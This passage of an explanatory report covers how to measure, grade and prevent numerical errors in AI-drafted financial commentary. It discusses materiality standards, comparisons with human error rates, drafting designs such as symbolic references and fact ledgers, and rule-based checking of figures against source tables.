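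Some documents are too rare to test this way. A US company writes three 10-Qs and one 10-K a year, so it would need 75 years to produce 300. It could run the system on old quarters or on other companies' filings, as Luo and colleagues did with 360 source bundles. But those came from only 30 companies, and the same source of error, such as Home Depot's annual cash flow statement, can recur in each year's fourth quarter, so the 360 memos are fewer than 360 independent trials. The model's training data may also include the published commentary for old quarters, which would make them easier to write about than the next one.

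How much "no errors found" proves also depends on the person or software doing the checking. If a checker misses half of the faulty reports, 300 clean results show only that no more than about 2% are faulty. In *NumTrace* (2026), which tests whether AI analysts attach figures to the right facts, fixing bugs in the scoring software raised Claude's pass rate from 70.8% to 93.8% on the same answers. On the test's hardest questions, about shares held jointly by several investors, an expert examined 14 claims that the software had passed and judged 11 of them wrong.

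False alarms are also a problem when real errors are rare. In the memo study, human reviewers disagreed with 6% of the refuted labels they examined. If that share holds for all 1,063 refuted labels, the checker wrongly refuted about 64 of 77,272 claims, or one in 1,200. That is four times the error rate a company would be trying to demonstrate. At such low rates, a person has to check every alarm before counting it as an error.

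A test result applies only to the version tested. Given the same prompt and the same clean statements, Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised a false alarm on all 43 sets where the earlier Sonnet 4 had raised none. Panda attributes many of the false alarms partly to the prompt, which listed simplified sums that real accounts don't always satisfy, and calls for evaluating each version separately. The models were checking statements, not drafting reports, but there is no obvious reason why drafting should be less prone to such jumps in error rate. A company that has spent months collecting 300 clean reports has to start again when its supplier replaces the model, and arguably when the company rewrites its own prompt or changes the layout of its tables.

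### Why a count is not enough

So far every error has counted equally, whether a draft gives revenue growth as 8.6% instead of 8.5% or reports a fall in profit as a rise. Accountants distinguish such errors by their materiality.

Companies and auditors have long used a rule of thumb that a misstatement of less than 5% is not material. The best-known answer to it is the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), in which staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, consider a company whose errors together overstate net income by 4%. May the company assume that the errors are immaterial because they fall below the threshold? The staff answer no. They accept 5% as an initial step, but it can't replace an analysis of the circumstances. (The bulletin gives the staff's interpretation and is not a formal rule of the Commission.)

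In most of the circumstances they list, a small error changes a conclusion. The error may hide a change in the trend of earnings or a failure to meet analysts' forecasts. It may turn a loss into a profit, make the company appear to meet a loan condition, or trigger a bonus for its managers. An error about a small division can be material if management has presented that division as important to the company's future.

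An invented company has revenue of $400 million and a net loss of $0.4 million, which its accounts print as "(0.4)". If a model overlooks the brackets and reports a profit of $0.4 million, investors will read that the company makes money when it loses money. The error is $0.8 million, which is 0.2% of revenue but 200% of the loss. This shows a weakness in the 5% rule of thumb, because someone has to choose which figure the 5% is a percentage of.

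*The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, by Acito, Burks and Johnson, examines companies' correspondence with the SEC about errors in their accounts. Managers typically compared an error with several benchmarks, most commonly earnings. In most cases they judged the error immaterial even though it exceeded 5% of earnings, often by a wide margin and in more than one period. They usually admitted this and argued that other considerations outweighed it. The SEC staff's warning against treating small errors as harmless left room for judgement, which companies in this correspondence used to excuse large errors.

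The international definition also covers obscured information. The IFRS Foundation's *Appendix B Application guidance* treats information as material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could plausibly influence the decisions of the main users of the accounts. Information can be material because of its nature, its size or both, either alone or combined with other information. Including "obscuring" is useful when judging a model's draft, because it covers a fall in profit that the draft reports correctly but too far down the text. Both this guidance and the SEC bulletin concern financial statements, while models mostly draft the commentary around them, but an IFRS Foundation staff paper proposes nearly the same definition for management commentary.

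Small errors can also add up. The SEC staff tell companies to consider each misstatement separately and then all of them together. They don't accept that errors cancel out. If a company overstates revenue and costs by the same amount, its profit is right but its revenue may still be materially wrong.

An error tolerance covers only errors that nobody has found, so it doesn't justify leaving a known error in a draft. In discussing companies' books and records, the SEC staff write that failing to correct an error is unlikely to be reasonable when the correction costs little and causes little delay. Changing "rose" to "fell" before release costs almost nothing.

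### Severity classes

A reviewer testing a drafting system can take error classes fairly directly from the SEC's list. The limits below are suggestions for a report that goes outside the company, and no regulator has set them.

| Class | Test | Example | Share of reports that may contain one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Reverses a conclusion, or conceals a loss, a missed forecast or a broken loan condition | "Operating profit rose 3.5%" when it fell 3.5% | 0.1% |
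| Major | Gives readers a wrong figure they might use, but leaves the main conclusions standing | Annual sales of building materials presented as one quarter's | 1% |
| Minor | Is wrong, but no reasonable reader would act differently | Revenue growth of 8.6% instead of 8.5% | 10% |

An error's severity depends on what readers will do with the figure. If a draft gives a company's debt as 3.01 times earnings when the true ratio is 2.99, the error is under 1% and usually minor. But it is critical if the company's lenders can demand repayment once the ratio passes 3.0.

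Unsupported claims and omissions need grading too. A reviewer can grade an unsupported claim by how much it would matter if it were false, and an omission by whether the missing fact would change the reader's conclusion. The Home Depot memo's omission of the extra week is critical by that test, because the extra week turned a fall in earnings per share into a rise.

The most serious errors should have the lowest permitted rate, so testing for them takes the most reports. Showing that fewer than 0.1% of reports contain a critical error takes about 3,000 reports without one, more than most finance departments will write in decades. A more practical approach is to check, in every report, each claim where an error would be critical. These are a small fraction of all claims, and most can be identified in advance because they concern the company's forecasts, the terms of its loans or whether profit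 rose or fell.

### How reports prepared by people compare

Allowing a model only one faulty report in a hundred may hold it to a higher standard than companies' own staff meet. Nobody seems to have measured contradicted claims in human-written commentary the way Luo and colleagues measured them in memos. Good data exist for three related kinds of work, each with its own definition of an error.

Spreadsheets are the closest comparison, because researchers have counted their errors both per cell and per file. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, puts the human error rate for simple but nontrivial tasks, such as writing and calculating, at 1% to 5% per action. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people working alone got an average of 3.9% of spreadsheet cells wrong. Panko then makes the same compounding argument as above, citing inspections of spreadsheets in actual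 use. Inspectors found errors in 94% of the 85 spreadsheets, and most inspections took several days.

Many of the errors behind that figure may not matter. Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008), in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, audited 25 working spreadsheets from five organisations and discussed every suspected error with the person who had built the file. Of 381 issues, 117 turned out to be errors. Nine of the spreadsheets had none. Correcting 47 of the errors changed nothing, often because the formula pointed to the wrong cell but that cell happened to contain the right value. Most of the others changed a result by less than 10%. Four changed it by more than 100%, and the largest error in money terms was over $100 million.

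Errors in the spreadsheets also cluster. In an earlier audit of 50 files, the same researchers had found errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells. At the lower rate, a file with 250 formulas would have an 87% chance of containing an error if errors were independent. For the later study, the researchers had asked for files with at least 250 formulas, yet only 16 of the 25 files, or 64%, contained any errors. The errors cluster for much the same reason as in the memos. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) reports that a single mistake in the earlier audit affected about ten cells on average, because people copy formulas.

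Powell and colleagues expected people to take more care when more was at stake, but found little evidence that they did. One of the best files scheduled staff at a medical practice, where a mistake would have done little harm, while some of the most error-prone calculated tax liabilities in the billions of dollars for a large financial firm.

The error rates for formula cells (0.8% to 1.8%) and memo claims (1.17% to 1.77%) are similar but not directly comparable. A formula cell is a step in a calculation, while a claim is a finished statement, often copied from a document that accountants had already checked, and copying ought to be easier than calculating.

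People who tag accounts in XBRL make some of the same mistakes as language models. XBRL US (2025), the format's US industry body, describes an SEC staff notice about a company whose readable filing gave the market value of its publicly held shares as $78 million, while its tagged data gave it as $78. *Structured Digital Reporting* (2026), from Britain's accounting regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, covers a detailed review of 30 listed companies' annual reports. One of the most common errors was in the scale of earnings per share, such as £45 instead of 45 pence. Some companies had also ignored warnings from the software that checks the tags.

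Neither regulator gives the share of tagged figures that were wrong. XBRL US (2016) announced that errors fell by 64% in a year after companies began using its first set of automatic checks, but this doesn't show how many remained. A count also wouldn't show how much the errors mattered. Foshag (2025), in *The Capital Market Effects of Machine-Readable Data Errors*, compared annual filings that broke these rules with filings that did not, and found no sign that the errors left investors worse informed or made share prices less efficient. The main reason appears to be that the errors had little bearing on the figures investors use.

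Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already filed, are at the other end of the severity scale. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, a serious or "Big R" restatement is one where the company or its auditors decide that the earlier accounts are unreliable. These occurred at a rate of about 3% a year from 2005 to 2024, according to *Data Points* (2025) from the PCAOB, which oversees US auditors. Ideagen's *Financial restatements report* counts 391 restatements of all kinds in 2025, down from 477 the year before.

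Comparing that 3% with the 40% of memos that contain a contradicted claim would be unfair to the models. A Big R restatement involves a serious error in accounts that a finance department prepared and auditors examined, while the memos were unreviewed drafts in which even a small error counted. The 3% also leaves out every error that nobody found. Among companies with a Big R restatement, 29% had changed auditors in the preceding year, compared with 11% of companies generally. New auditors may have found what the old ones missed, although companies in trouble may also be more likely to change auditors. The errors also differ in kind. The most common subject of restatements in 2025 was the treatment of debt and equity, which usually depends more on accounting judgement than on copying a figure into a sentence.

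Mondaq reports that Britain's Financial Reporting Council reviewed 222 annual reports in its 2024/25 season and sent substantive questions about 37% of them. That figure isn't comparable to the error rate in the memos, because a question means that the regulator needed more information to understand the report, and the answer may show that nothing was wrong.

A fair comparison of models and human analysts would use the same source bundles, word limit and checker for both, and would grade errors in both sets of memos by severity. It would also have to count errors before and after review, because companies rarely publish an analyst's work until someone else has read it.

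## Drafting so that figures come from the data

In the memos that Luo and colleagues studied, most of the contradicted claims were wrong values or wrong growth calculations. A company can prevent many of these errors by having software, instead of the model, insert the figures into the text. The table lists five ways of dividing the work between software and model, starting with the one that leaves the model least to decide. The order is approximate because real systems often combine several.

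| Design | What goes in | What the model writes | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | A table of figures | Nothing | Wrong data; rules that don't fit the case |
| Symbolic references | A table with named fields | Sentences with field names in place of figures | Wrong field; wrong words around a right figure |
| Executed calculation | A question and the data | A program or query, then a sentence about its result | Wrong inputs; wrong formula |
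| Fact ledger | A list of approved facts | Sentences that cite or link the facts | Wrong or missing entries; unsupported linking text |
| Free drafting | Whole documents | Everything | Any of these, plus miscopied figures and wrong arithmetic |

### Fixed templates and the Associated Press

In a fixed template, people write the sentences in advance and leave gaps for the figures, and rules choose between alternative words. *Automated Summarization of Financial News Using Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a simple one for share prices. Code calculates the change, and an if/else rule then picks "increase" or "decrease". (A language model later summarises these sentences, but it no longer has to work out the sign.)

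The best-documented user of templates is the Associated Press (AP), the US news agency. *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories* (Colford, 2014) announced its plan to automate most of its stories about US companies' earnings. *How automation helps the AP write earnings stories* (Roush, 2015) describes how analysts at Zacks Investment Research collected the figures from filings, press releases and share prices. Wordsmith, a program made by Automated Insights, then assembled the stories under rules that AP editors had helped to set. Output rose about tenfold, to more than 3,000 stories a quarter.

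The AP's editors found a fair number of errors in testing. An AP editor told White, in *Automated earnings stories multiply*, that once they had dealt with those, mistakes became rare and almost all came from figures that someone had entered wrongly. The editor also said that reporters had made far more errors when they wrote the stories by hand. However, the AP gave no error rates, and it partly owned Automated Insights at the time.

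Its best-known mistake came in July 2015. According to Business Insider's *Humans*, an automated story reported that Netflix shares had fallen 71% since the start of the year, when their value had doubled. Netflix had just split each share into seven, and the data did not reflect the split, according to *How computers are now writing business news stories* (Armstrong, 2016). A share that doubles in value and then splits seven ways trades at two-sevenths of its old price, which is a fall of 71%. The software's arithmetic was correct, as was its rule for describing a negative number as "decreased".

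The AP still uses the method. Its *Netflix Q2 Earnings Snapshot* (2026), which carries an Automated Insights credit, reports that revenue of $12.56 billion "did not meet Street forecasts" of $12.57 billion. The shortfall is less than 0.1%, and a reporter might well have called the result in line with forecasts. The rule apparently checks only which number is larger. The story also gives expected revenue "in the range of $12.86 billion", presumably because the template has room for two figures and Netflix supplied one. The story doesn't explain any of the results.

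People trade on the AP's automated stories even though they contain nothing new. Ed deHaan, Elizabeth Blankespoor and Christina Zhu studied 2,268 mid-sized companies from 2012 to 2015, as the AP was extending its automated coverage. According to Foster School of Business' *I, Robot Journalist*, the stories raised abnormal trading volume (trading beyond a company's usual level) by 11% on average, probably because small investors read them, but did not change how quickly prices reflected the news. According to Nieman Lab's *The AP's automated coverage of the stock market increases trading* (2016), 57% of the companies had received no AP coverage before. An error in a routine automated text can therefore reach investors who have little else to compare it with.

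### References in place of numbers

With symbolic references, the model writes the sentence but puts the name of a data field wherever a figure belongs. Software then replaces each name with its value. For the invented wholesaler, whose operating profit fell from $51.3 million to $49.5 million, the model might write:

`Operating profit {{profit.direction}} {{profit.change}} to {{profit.this_year}}.`

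The reader sees "Operating profit fell 3.5% to $49.5 million." The word "fell" comes from its own field, which a rule fills by comparing the two years. Without that field, the model could write `Operating profit rose {{profit.change}}`, repeating the original error but with a link to a correct figure in the table. A wrong field name is just as harmful, because using the revenue fields for direction and change would make the sentence report that operating profit rose 8.5%. The method has no effect on "reflecting higher freight costs", because that phrase contains no figure.

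*Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested the approach mainly on summaries of basketball games, which are as dense with figures as earnings commentary. GPT-3.5 chose the right field 99.77% of the time and GPT-4 99.52%. A simple program that searched finished text for matching values was right only 35% to 46% of the time, presumably because many fields contain the same number. At the two models' error rates, a report with 50 references would have an 11% to 21% chance of containing at least one wrong reference if the errors were independent, though current models probably do better.

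The researchers also measured checking time by asking 60 people to judge whether summaries matched their tables. They had planted errors in some summaries by swapping one reference for another with a similar value. When readers could hover over a figure to see its source, they decided 20% faster and felt 5% more confident, but they did not find more of the errors. The time saved is useful, though the extra confidence is slightly worrying because links to the source should expose this kind of error.

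References can also make a weaker model's writing worse. On 32 questions about companies' finances, GPT-3.5 gave 30 acceptable answers when it wrote normally and 21 with references. GPT-4 gave between 28 and 30 either way.

Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes a looser version, in which the model types the number but attaches a tag linking it to a record with an entity, period and unit. The display software compares the number with the record and marks it as verified only if they match under a stated rule, so untagged numbers stay unmarked. If the rule allowed rounding to whole numbers, "6%" would pass for the Philippines' growth in 2024, which official data put at 5.7%. The mark doesn't cover the words around the number. Solatorio proves that the software cannot mark a number as verified without a matching record, but doesn't measure accuracy or checking time.

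### Calculations run as code

If a draft needs a margin or growth rate that the table lacks, the model can write a short program or database query, and software can run it to calculate the figure.

How much this helps depends on the model and the task. *FinVeriQA* (Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues, 2026) gave models 100 financial calculations and asked for only a number in reply. Mistral-7B, an older small model, got 29% right and in one case turned a fall of 9.44% into a rise of 6.83%. Ministral 3 8B, a newer small model, got 72% right and dropped the minus sign from every change it got wrong. GPT-5 tried 50 of the problems and solved 49. Python solved all 100, but it had also produced the answer key.

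A strong model needs little help calculating a single growth rate from two given figures, but calculations that require finding and combining many cells are much harder. In *FinSheet-Bench* (2026), the three best models, working without code, were about 90% accurate on simple spreadsheet lookups but just above 30% accurate on complex calculations. *Bridging the Arithmetic Gap* (2026) reports that moving the calculation into code improved results on complex tasks more than using a larger model did.

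Code can also do the arithmetic correctly on the wrong inputs. The wholesaler's operating margin is $49.5 million divided by this year's revenue of $412.6 million, or 12.0%. A program that divided by last year's revenue of $380.2 million would return 13.0% every time. The draft would then show the margin falling by 0.5 percentage points instead of 1.5.

Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, object to programs written by models because the model still chooses the inputs and the formula. They prefer to take the formula from a source independent of the answer, such as the calculations that companies declare in their XBRL filings. *CIFQA* (2026) describes a system in which fixed programs handle interest, day counts and tax deductions, and the model only interprets the question and words the answer.

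Code written in advance covers only what its programmers expected. Rajpurohit and colleagues also built a system with prewritten calculations, but these covered only changes in revenue. When the researchers asked the system how NVIDIA's revenue and margins had changed, its answer left out margins.

### A ledger of approved facts

A fact ledger is a list of facts approved before drafting starts. Each entry should tie a value to its company, period, measure and unit. The model may use only what is on the list.

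Errors can also enter when the ledger is filled. In *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (Agand, 2026), ordinary code reads the tables, while a model proposes facts from the text and must supply a quotation for each. Software then checks that the quotation or its figure appears in the source and that the name of the measure fits the passage. It rejected 754 of the 2,541 proposed facts, or 30%.

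Agand tested the ledger and executed code separately and together on financial questions from existing benchmarks.

| How the system found evidence | How it produced the answer | Correct | Answers with an ungrounded figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | Model's own reasoning | 39.2% | 4.1% |
| Ledger and search | Model's own reasoning | 37.4% | 5.3% |
| Ordinary search | Executed code | 40.4% | 1.8% |
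| Ledger and search | Executed code | 49.1% | 1.2% |

The percentages imply a test of 171 questions. Adding code alone produced two more correct answers, adding the ledger alone produced three fewer, and adding both produced 17 more. According to Agand, the ledger found more of the right evidence but made the prompts longer and denser, and the model often failed to produce a usable answer from them unless it could write code. The number of answers with ungrounded figures fell from about seven to two, which Agand describes as near-zero hallucination. But the full system still got about half the questions wrong, mostly for other reasons, such as failing to find the evidence.

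Besides the source and the figures, each ledger entry in *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) fixes the direction of the result and how strongly the text may state it. Software prints the figures, and the model writes only the linking sentences. The researchers' comparison included a template whose gaps the model filled by choosing findings from the data. They tested the method on medical statistics, so the results may not carry over fully to finance.

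| | Free drafting | Template filled by the model | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of figures between repeated runs, brain-scan reports | 32.3% | 61.1% | 98.5% |
| Overlap of figures between repeated runs, clinical-trial reports | 74.7% | 79.5% | 100% |
| Trial reports that reversed the direction of the result | 12.0% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Median seconds to write a brain-scan report | 111.9 | 123.9 | 77.3 |

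The high overlap is unsurprising because the ledger fixes the figures before the model writes. It also doesn't show that the reports are correct, since they could all contain the same error. The reversals are more informative. Software also printed the figures in the template, but the model still chose what went into the gaps and reversed results about as often as when drafting freely. The ledger had no reversals because it stored the direction of each result, which the researchers had taken from the trial data beforehand. If a stored direction had been wrong, the report would have repeated the error.

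In one example, a brain-scan analysis found 10,041 connections that differed between obese people and people of normal weight, but only eight remained after the researchers adjusted for body mass index. A draft that quoted only the first number could mislead readers even though the number is correct, so the ledger stores both numbers as one claim and permits only cautious wording. A similar entry could prevent drafts from quoting Home Depot's 7.1% rise in earnings per share without the $0.30 that came from the extra week, but only if someone first noticed that week.

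A ledger also needs a check that its entries are about the right company. Rajpurohit and colleagues' system gives the model a ledger of numbered notes and rejects any draft with a figure that isn't in them. When they asked their prototype about NVIDIA, it was still using a sample file about AMD, another chipmaker. The answer presented AMD's revenue as NVIDIA's, and it passed on the first attempt because every figure matched a note.

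In a separate test, the researchers altered one figure in the evidence for each of 60 questions. Checking the answers against the altered evidence caught 35% of the resulting errors, while checking them against the original passages caught 77%. The 77% is an upper limit because the right passage for each question was known in advance, but it is still a good reason to check a draft against the original documents as well as the ledger.

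### Documents in the prompt

In free drafting, the model receives the documents and writes everything, as in the memo study. Supplying the data does improve accuracy a great deal. When Rajpurohit and colleagues asked Mistral-7B for ten current share prices from memory, its answers were off by 210% on average. Its prices for Alphabet and Amazon predated those companies' share splits, much like the AP's Netflix data. With the current quotes in the prompt, it copied all ten exactly.

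Copying one price from a short prompt is much easier than finding the right row in hundreds of pages. The memo-writing systems also had the companies' documents, yet about two in five of their memos contained a contradicted claim. Still, free drafting has the advantage of needing almost no preparation, and it can use anything in the documents, including facts that nobody thought to put in a table.

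### What to leave to the model

Drawing figures, units, periods and words such as "rose" from the data takes almost nothing away from a report, because a good writer has no choice about them anyway. Most of the trade-off is in deciding which facts to include and how to explain them.

A template fixes which facts a report includes before anyone has seen the quarter's results, so it will miss whatever is unusual about them. A model drafting without a template could include unusual facts, but Codex was given the whole Home Depot release and did not mention the extra week. A ledger can require some entries, such as a fall in profit or a change in the length of the period, and let the model choose among the rest. This would prevent some omissions, but only of facts that someone had thought to require.

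Causes are harder to draw from the data than figures, because the tables seldom contain them. One option is to record each confirmed cause, such as the wholesaler's freight costs, in its own ledger entry, with a document or a named person as the source. If there is no such entry, the draft would report the fall in profit without explaining it, which is duller but safer. The model could still suggest possible causes to the reviewer in a separate list.

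How much preparation is worth doing depends on how often the company writes the same report. A monthly summary uses mostly the same measures each time, so a ledger and a few tested calculations should soon save more work than they took to set up. For an investment memo about an unfamiliar company, it may be worth preparing only references and executed code for the main figures, and letting the model write the surrounding text more freely.

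The AP divided its stories by importance. Armstrong reports that in 2016 AP journalists still essentially wrote the stories about roughly 100 of the largest companies. For another 250 to 300, they checked the facts and added context to the automated text. Software wrote the rest, which were mostly about companies whose results the AP had not covered before.

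## Checking figures against the source tables

Ordinary software can compare a draft's figures with the source tables, however the model produced the draft. Most of the difficulty is in finding the right source number for each figure and deciding how large a difference rounding can explain.

### One claim, step by step

The Home Depot memo reports net sales of $39.7 billion, up 14.1%. A rule-based checker could handle the sentence like this:

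1. Extract the figures. There are two, a level of $39.7 billion and a rise of 14.1%.
2. Identify the company, measure, period, unit and accounting basis of each. The sentence names only some of these, so the software takes the rest from headings and from the file that describes the bundle.
3. Find the fact with the same description. The source tables give net sales of $39,704 million for the quarter and $34,786 million a year earlier.
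4. Recompute anything derived. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a rise of 14.14%.
5. Compare within a tolerance. The draft differs from the table by $4 million and 0.04 percentage points, and rounding explains both differences.
6. Accept the claim if it matches, reject it if the right fact has a different value, and abstain if the fact or the formula can't be found.

If the software abstains because it finds no fact for the right period and measure, it can still report what it did find. A note that $19.8 billion matches the annual cash flow, not the quarterly one, would let a reviewer correct that row of the memo in seconds.

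A figure's accounting basis is easy to get wrong. US companies publish figures under the official accounting rules (GAAP) and also adjusted, "non-GAAP" figures that leave out items such as one-off costs. Luo and colleagues point out that adjusted measures with similar names can involve different adjustments. XBRL tags aren't enough to tell GAAP and non-GAAP figures apart, because a company may create its own tag for a GAAP figure when no standard tag fits.

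Recalculating figures from a draft's own table can miss errors, because a table that copies both years' figures from the wrong row is still arithmetically consistent. In the memo study, recalculating growth from the memo's own table exposed at most one refuted claim per system. Comparing claims with facts extracted from the companies' documents, or searching the text, exposed nearly all the others.

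### Matching sentences to tables

German researchers were automating the third step before language models could draft whole reports. A group at the research institute Fraunhofer and the accounting firm PwC began in 2019 with a tool that ranked a report's passages by relevance to each accounting requirement, according to *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models* (Berger, Hillebrand and colleagues, 2025). Checking whether figures agreed required more detail, so the group built KPI-Check, which Hillebrand, Deußer and colleagues (2022) describe in *Towards automating Numerical Consistency Checks in Financial Reports*.

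KPI-Check links figures in sentences to rows of the balance sheet and income statement. A small language model finds each measure in a sentence, along with its values for this year and last. A filter discards sentences that probably have no counterpart in the table, and a classifier decides which measures in the remaining sentences match which table rows. The classifier receives the names of the measures but not the numbers. Otherwise it could learn to pair equal numbers and miss the pairs an auditor most wants to see, where the measure is the same but the numbers differ.

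The researchers had 7,548 German annual reports, too many to label by hand, so they labelled the training examples by matching numbers. Of 100 sampled pairs labelled as matches, 97 were correct. But relying on values also caused errors. In one report, the text gave the previous year's net income as 1,078,302.11 thousand euros, while the income statement gave the same digits in plain euros. Number matching labelled these as unrelated, although they were the same measure with a thousandfold error. In another report, it paired the supervisory board's pay with "other provisions" because both came to about 16,000 euros in both years. KPI-Check classified both pairs correctly.

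The tool was much less reliable overall. About 73% of the links it reported were correct, and it found about 73% of the links that existed. Matching names by spelling alone did far worse, at 49% and 41% respectively. With more than a quarter of its reported links wrong, the tool can still help an auditor who checks each one, but nobody could release a report based on its output alone.

*Document-Level Tabular Numerical Cross-Checking* (Pang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related problem of finding the same fact in different tables of Chinese company documents. Over 20% of the facts in such documents appear more than once. The mining company BHP's 2024 annual report, for instance, gives its net assets of $49,120 million in three tables. Pairing the figures is hard, but once software has done it, simple rules can compare them. An auditor's report in the paper's data contains 8,825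 numbers on average, and for each true pair there are about 73,000 false ones.

Their system also hides the numbers from the model that makes the final decision. On annual reports, 90.0% of the pairs it reported were correct, and it found 91.6% of the true pairs, taking about 41 seconds per document. An annual report has 717 true pairs on average, so at those rates the system would also report about 73 false ones. Most of these would presumably contain different values and set off a false alarm. Still, an earlier and less accurate system reduced auditors' hours by 52% to 68%, according to Pang and colleagues.

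Companies can avoid much of this work if the figures in their sources come from a fact ledger or already carry XBRL tags.

### How much difference rounding explains

The usual tolerance is half a unit in the last reported place, which is 0.5 million for a figure given to the nearest million and 0.05 percentage points for a percentage with one decimal. A larger difference can't come from rounding alone if the source figure is exact or much more precise than the draft's.

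Hall and colleagues use this rule in VeriFin, taking the last place from the filing. This works if the answer is as precise as the filing. But the Home Depot memo gives sales in billions with one decimal, so its last place is $100 million and the tolerance should be $50 million. At the filing's tolerance of $0.5 million, a checker would reject "$39.7 billion" for being $4 million too low. A checker for prose has to take the tolerance from the draft's figure when that figure is less precise than the filing's.

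Growth rates are harder to check from rounded figures. The memo's table lists operating income of $4.5 billion against $4.1 billion a year earlier, a rise of 8.5%. Dividing 4.5 by 4.1 gives a rise of 9.8%, which makes the 8.5% look like an error, but rounding can explain the difference. The 4.5 can stand for anything from 4.45 to 4.55, and the 4.1 for anything from 4.05 to 4.15, so the actual growth could be anywhere from 7.2% (4.45 / 4.15 − 1) to 12.3% (4.55 / 4.05 − 1).

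The same thing happens throughout the table. Five rows give amounts in billions of dollars, and in four of them the printed amounts don't reproduce the printed change to one decimal:

| | Printed amounts, $ billion | Change stated | Change from printed amounts | Range that rounding allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net sales | 39.7 and 34.8 | +14.1% | +14.1% | +13.8% to +14.4% |
| Gross profit | 13.0 and 11.5 | +13.3% | +13.0% | +12.1% to +14.0% |
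| Operating income | 4.5 and 4.1 | +8.5% | +9.8% | +7.2% to +12.3% |
| Net earnings | 3.0 and 2.8 | +7.0% | +7.1% | +3.5% to +10.9% |
| Operating cash flow | 19.8 and 21.2 | −6.4% | −6.6% | −7.1% to −6.1% |

A checker that recalculated figures from the draft and allowed a difference of 0.05 points would raise four false alarms in five rows. The study's checker compared the rows with the source documents and raised none.

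Widening the tolerance to the full range would remove the false alarms, but the test would be so weak that a draft giving operating income growth as 12% would pass. The checker therefore has to recalculate from the unrounded table. With net sales in millions, the range that rounding allows is less than a hundredth of a percentage point wide. If only rounded figures are available, the checker can still rule out some claims, such as 13% growth in operating income, but can seldom confirm that a claim is right.

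A looser tolerance of perhaps 1% or 5%, which some companies might prefer, would spare reviewers trivial differences but let more errors through. Panda tested 15 fixed rules on the accounts of 43 companies, in which errors of different sizes had been planted for the study. The rules caught 52.8% of the errors with a tolerance of 0.01%, 38.6% with 1%, and 21.5% with 5%. It seems better to keep the tolerance at what rounding can explain and to judge afterwards whether each difference is material.

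### Totals, and agreement between statements

Some errors show up only when a checker looks at several figures together. The Home Depot memo, for example, presents the annual sales of three product groups as quarterly sales. A rule that the parts can't exceed the total would have caught this error.

A useful set of rules for a whole report might be:

- The parts of a table add up to its total.
- A fact that appears in the text and in several tables has the same value in each.
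- Assets equal liabilities plus shareholders' equity.
- Net income on the income statement equals the figure at the start of the cash flow statement.
- The year's opening balances equal the previous year's closing balances, unless the company has restated them.

Rounding can also make a correct total differ from the sum of the printed figures. If three divisions earn $1.4 million each, a table rounded to the nearest million shows 1, 1 and 1, with a total of 4. XBRL International's *Calculations 1.1*, a specification for checking tagged accounts, allows for this by treating each figure as the range of values it may have been rounded from. Each 1 stands for 0.5 to 1.5, so the three together stand for 1.5 to 4.5. This overlaps with the range for the printed 4, which is 3.5 to 4.5, so the table is consistent. The allowance grows with the number of items, and rounding alone can make a column of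 ten figures miss its printed total by as much as five units.

Some companies cut off the extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest unit, so 3.7 becomes 3. This changes the range of exact values a reported figure could represent, so the checker needs to know which method the company used.

The previous XBRL check ignored rounding, so it gave false warnings about correct totals, and it skipped any calculation involving a fact that appeared more than once. In its guidance on the new version, XBRL International warns that false alarms will still occur when parts of a total are missing. It advises regulators that collect filings from many companies against requiring reports to be free of inconsistencies. The new version doesn't compare one period with another, so opening and closing balances need a separate rule.

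Missing line items can create a large gap between the sum of the visible items and the stated total. In Panda's simplified accounts for Cisco, the visible current assets (cash, receivables and inventory) add up to $18.2 billion, against a stated total of $35.0 billion. The total is correct, but the other $16.8 billion is in items that Panda's data left out. A rule that added up the visible items would flag the total as wrong, as one of the language models in the study did.

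For the same reason, adding rules to Panda's checker caught more errors but also caused false alarms. The original 15 rules held exactly in the clean accounts, so they raised no false alarms. They caught every planted error that broke a link between two statements, but only 31% of the errors in sums and 14.2% of those between years. Extending the set to 30 rules caught every error but also flagged every clean set of accounts. One added rule equated capital spending with all cash used for investing, and so ignored acquisitions. This trade-off should be less severe for a company's own finance department, which has the complete accounts and can write rules that include every item.

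A failed check doesn't show where the error came from. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which concerns software that reads figures from scanned documents, advises evaluators to separate inconsistencies in the source from those the software introduced. With AI drafts, a simple way to do this is to run the rules on the source bundle before the model starts writing.

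### VeriFin

VeriFin, which Hall and colleagues released in August 2026, applies most of this procedure to single numerical answers about company filings. In one test question, a model must give Apple's total operating expenses for fiscal 2025. The researchers removed the total from the income statement, so the model has to calculate it.

VeriFin retrieves passages from the filing, and a language model answers the question from them. VeriFin does not use this answer again until the final comparison. A language model also proposes a plan for checking the answer, which specifies the measure, period, unit, inputs and formula.

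Ordinary software checks this plan against the filing. It looks up an XBRL fact for each input, with the right concept, period and unit, and uses the filed value even if the model read a different one. The formula must come from the question, the calculations the company declares in its XBRL filing, a registry of standard financial definitions, or a definition in the filing's text. If an input or the formula has no such source, VeriFin abstains.

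Apple's filing gives research and development costs of $34,550 million and selling, general and administrative costs of $27,601 million, and their sum is the total:

34,550 + 27,601 = 62,151

The last step uses Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true at once. In this example, the four conditions are that the first cost is 34,550, the second is 27,601, the total is their sum, and the model's answer is within 0.5 of the total. If the model answered 62,151, all four can be true, so VeriFin accepts the answer. If it answered 57,467, which was the previous year's total, they can't all be true, so VeriFin rejects the answer and identifies the conditions that conflict.

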